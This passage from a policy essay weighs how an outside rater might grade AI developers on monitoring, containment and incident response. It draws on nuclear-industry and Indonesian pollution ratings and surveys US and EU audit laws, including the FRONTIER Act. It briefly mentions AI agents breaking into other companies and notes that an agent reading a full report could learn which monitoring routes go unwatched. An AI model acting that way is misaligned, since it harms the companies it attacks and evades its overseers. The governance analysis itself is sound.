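The commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped make the industry safer. Emergency shutdowns had become much rarer since the 1980s. It's hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because every utility belonged to it and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. The commission also noted the Union of Concerned Scientists' criticism that INPO hadn't inspected some plants rigorously enough and that its funding from the industry might compromise it.

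### Doubts about copying INPO

The commission wanted the oil industry to create a similar institute, but it listed several reasons why an exact copy might fail. Nuclear plants stayed in one place and used a small number of known designs, while oil companies kept moving to new locations with new technology. The oil industry was also more fragmented. Companies might refuse to let a competitor's engineers see their methods, and they would need assurance that cooperating on safety wouldn't break competition law.

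Most of these doubts apply to AI developers at least as strongly. Their technology changes faster than drilling does, and a peer inspector on loan from a competitor would learn how the company trains its models. Fragmentation is less of a problem because a few companies dominate the frontier, although they are spread across three continents.

The larger difference is that an AI developer can gain from a competitor's accident. Most American utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so one utility gained almost nothing when another's plant closed. If a developer has to withdraw a model, its competitors can take its customers within days. They may still suffer together if the public turns against AI, and the break-ins of 2026 led to demands for laws covering all of them. So a chief executive who hears that a rival has a 4 for containment has reasons both to help and to keep quiet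 and wait.

The commission insisted that the oil institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied on the industry's behalf. One industry representative told the commission that those standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level nearly every company could already meet. An AI industry body that lobbied against regulation would have the same conflict of interest.

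It also insisted that self-policing must only supplement government oversight. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it fundamentally flawed, after banks such as Bear Stearns misjudged the risk that house prices would fall.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more optimistic. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, they draw on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI by using the companies' own expertise. That seems right for sharing methods. But an insurer and a regulator backed INPO's grades, and AI developers don't yet have either in that form.

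### What public grades can do

SALP grades reached far more people than INPO's did. The NRC Office of the Inspector General wrote that the grades significantly affected utilities' financial ratings, press coverage and public opinion. To varying degrees, they also influenced the state commissions that decide how much utilities can charge. A utility with poor grades could therefore find it harder to raise its prices and more expensive to borrow. The Office didn't measure these effects, but the utilities' long campaign to get rid of the grades suggests that the effects were real.

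Indonesia provides better evidence that publication can change behaviour. In 1995 its environment agency began a programme called PROPER, which gave 187 factories a colour rating for how well they controlled water pollution. Gold was the best, followed by green, blue, red and black. Blue meant the factory met the legal standard, and about two-thirds of the factories fell short of it. The agency had little capacity to enforce the law in court, so it relied on publicity.

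It first praised the five green factories in public and told the others their colours privately, giving them about six months to improve before it named them. In that time the number of black factories fell from six to three, and the share meeting the standard rose from about 35% to 41%.

Those changes could have had other causes, so the economists Jorge García, Thomas Sterner and Shakeb Afsah later compared factories in the programme with factories outside it. They estimated that the programme cut factories' water pollution, relative to output, by roughly a third. The factories with the worst records responded most. The agency chose which factories to include, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Afsah had also worked on the programme. Still, the effect is large for a scheme that mostly just published results.

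A factory owner can lower water pollution by installing treatment equipment, and an inspector can measure the result at the pipe. An AI developer with a low grade for incident response may find the remedy less obvious and the improvement harder to prove. Publishing area grades would therefore probably achieve less than the Indonesian results suggest, at least until raters can define the grade levels as clearly as a pollution limit.

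### How consequences can spoil the grades

The more a grade is worth, the more a developer will do to get a good one, and some of that effort won't make anyone safer.

Publishing grades may make staff less candid. INPO encouraged openness by keeping the grades private and removing the plant's name when it circulated lessons to other utilities. Nobody has compared interviews under public and private grades, so we don't know how much candour INPO gained this way. Publication can also make the rater less open, as when one NRC region kept its inspection hours out of SALP reports.

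A rater could promise not to lower the grade for a fault that staff volunteer and the developer repairs before the closing date. It should also keep interview notes out of the published report. Removing names would conceal a developer's identity less well than it concealed a plant's for INPO. An unnamed plant could be any of 66 sites, but readers would immediately recognize OpenAI in a lesson about 1,200 agents sharing a message board.

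Developers will also prepare for the visit. Plants sent INPO their data in advance and knew roughly when the next team would come, since teams came every two years. SALP later emphasized the last six months of the cycle, which gave plants a reason to concentrate their effort near the end. Plants therefore had the opportunity to change things for the inspectors, but this doesn't show how much they did.

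Some preparation for an assessment is useful, such as writing an overdue on-call rota. To check whether people still follow the rota months later, the rater can sample alerts from the whole cycle, including the weeks just after the last visit, and run drills on dates that only one or two senior people know.

Pressure for higher grades is harder to see from outside. About 40% of INPO's grades were 1s, another 40 to 50% were 2s, and only 10 to 15% were 3s or 4s. The plants may have deserved these grades, since the industry had improved a great deal. But the same distribution would appear if inspectors, many of whom would return to jobs at other plants, had slowly become more generous. Because of the secrecy, an outsider can't tell which happened.

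Part of the answer is back-checks and fees that don't depend on the developer. The people who use the grades can also help by avoiding sharp thresholds. Suppose a government offers a $200 million contract only to developers at level 3 or above for monitoring. A developer at level 2 would lose the whole $200 million because of a single judgement, and would have its best lawyers dispute the result of one drill. If the government instead let a level 2 developer sell its agents with narrower permissions, for perhaps $150 million, the lower grade would cost the developer only about $50 million. The rater should have no say in these prices, so that it can grade a fault without considering how much money the developer will lose.

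Finally, a company may neglect whatever the rater doesn't grade. PROPER at first covered only water pollution, so a factory could have kept its blue rating while emitting more smoke. Under SALP, the regulator itself neglected plant design while grading engineering. At an AI developer, managers might move engineers off an ungraded team, such as one that studies emotional dependence on chatbots, to improve the grade for capability evaluation.

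Each cycle, the rater could examine one extra topic, chosen at random after the developer has finished preparing, and describe what it finds without grading it. It could also request staff numbers for every safety team, including those whose work isn't graded. The rater should ask about any team that lost a third of its people in the months before a visit.

### What could give a grade force now

Illinois has the strongest requirement for outside scrutiny in the United States. Its SB 315, approved in 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the audit requirement the bill's main distinguishing characteristic.

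CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluation, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside assessor. A Michigan bill would require outside evaluation, but it isn't close to passing.

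SB 813, the Californian bill that offers some protection from lawsuits to developers that use licensed verifiers, asks for certification rather than a grade.

CSIS notes that the European Union's AI Act doesn't mandate outside evaluation either. But companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, which they can do to show that they comply with the Act, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one they have already assessed, or if they searched for evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators. The required tests are of models, so they would inform a grade for capability evaluation but reveal little about who answers alerts.

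| Measure | What it asks for | Binding? | Grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit of large developers from 2028 | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Disclosure of whether outsiders assessed the model | Yes, but the assessment is optional | No |
| California SB 813 (proposed) | Certification by a licensed verifier | No, though it brings legal protection | No |
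| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Only for companies that sign | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the biggest developers | Would be | No, though it sets a minimum standard |
| Insurance | Whatever the insurer wants to know | Only through the policy | Could be |
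| Procurement | Whatever the buyer writes into the contract | Only through the contract | Could be |

None of the laws or agreements requires a grade, but audits would still help a rater. An auditor in Illinois will have to see much of the evidence the rater needs, and the developer could agree to share the audit file with the rater. Illinois could also tell auditors to report their findings under fixed headings, such as monitoring and incident response. This small change to the form of the audit would let anyone compare companies area by area.

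Much of the pressure on utilities to earn good INPO grades came from insurance, but insurance may put less pressure on AI developers. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited covers damage to a utility's own plant, which the utility has good reason to insure against. When a developer's agents break into another company, that company suffers most of the damage. The developer will want insurance against that only if it expects courts to make it pay, and the richest developers may prefer to bear the risk themselves. Smaller developers would feel more pressure, especially if an insurer covered agent accidents only for companies rated level 2 or above for monitoring.

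Buyers could start using the grades without a new law. A bank that lets a developer's agents into its systems could ask for the latest area grades and set the agents' permissions accordingly. It probably cares most about deployment safeguards and incident response, and it might accept a poor grade for containment of tests, since an escape would harm someone else. Buyers will therefore press developers to improve some grades much more than others.

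### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed American proposal on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Their bill sets different duties for large and very large developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Both figures cover the preceding three years.

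*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill, would require every large developer to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer had followed it. The auditor would get timely access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. It would have to describe any material departures from the framework and assess whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. Within 30 days, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

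These are good terms for access, and the auditor's findings on authority would be useful to any rater. The developer would still choose and pay its auditor, although the bill bars the two from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the result. A compliance audit also measures a company against its own promises, but the government's minimum requirements for frameworks would limit how weak those promises could be.

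Very large developers would face something closer to a rating. A licensed "independent verification organization" would continually assess whether the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This pass mark is very hard to apply, because two honest verifiers could agree completely about a developer's monitoring and still disagree about how much good its model will do.

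Under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report the weaknesses they find, but also a reason to report every weakness they can imagine, and a developer that received 400 warnings might miss the important one. Grading each area would help, because the verifier would have to say which weaknesses mattered enough to lower a grade.

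A government with the power to act would back up the verifiers, as the NRC did for INPO. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then provisionally suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. After a written finding, the Secretary could issue a final order lasting up to 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. Violating an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

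The bill has not become law, and its content is changing. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December as part of a larger package. OpenAI supports the bill's outside audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

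Then the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Her version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

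The July version would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on developers. Its sponsors named SB 315 among the laws they had in mind, so the country's firmest audit requirement might have disappeared before the first audit took place. The main change in the outline that Trahan released on 19 November is that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet released the full text.

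### Three ways to publish

A rater can't wait for Congress to decide who should see its grades. It has three main options:

| Design | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public area grades, confidential findings | Customers, insurers, investors and job applicants | Readers have to trust the rater |
| Grades to the regulator and board only | A regulator that can stop work, and directors who will act | Nobody else can tell whether they acted |
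| Full publication | Researchers and other raters who want to check the grades | Helps attackers, and discourages developers from giving access |

Restricting the grades to regulators and boards comes closest to INPO's system. It protects candour and lets the rater describe a security hole in detail. In a country where a regulator can suspend a model, this might be enough to get a dangerous fault repaired. Without such a regulator, the repair depends on the directors, who may also be worried about a competitor's next release. Customers and bystanders would learn nothing, just as the people who lived near Peach Bottom learned nothing. The design could still suit a first trial, when the levels are untested and a wrong grade could seriously harm a developer.

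Publishing the full report would let outsiders judge the rater by comparing each grade with the evidence, as they can with SaferAI's scores for written frameworks. But those frameworks were already public, so SaferAI revealed nothing confidential. A thief, or an agent that could read the internet, could learn from a full report on monitoring exactly which routes nobody watches. Developers that expected such a report would probably show the rater less. The rater could wait a year before publishing the details, to give the developer time to repair the faults and replace the models, but some faults will last longer than that.

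Publishing the area grades and keeping the findings confidential seems best for most purposes. A customer could see that monitoring had fallen from level 3 to level 2, and the rater could publish a short reason, such as "monitors did not cover all security tests", without naming the tests. The board and any regulator would get the full findings. Outsiders couldn't check the grade, so this design depends heavily on second panels and back-checks.

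The rater would also have to decide how to handle the first grades, and Indonesia's approach is attractive. The rater could tell every developer its grades privately in the first cycle, set the publication date in advance, and reassess the weak areas just before publishing. A developer graded level 0 for security would then have a few months to improve before publication alerted potential thieves to the weakness.
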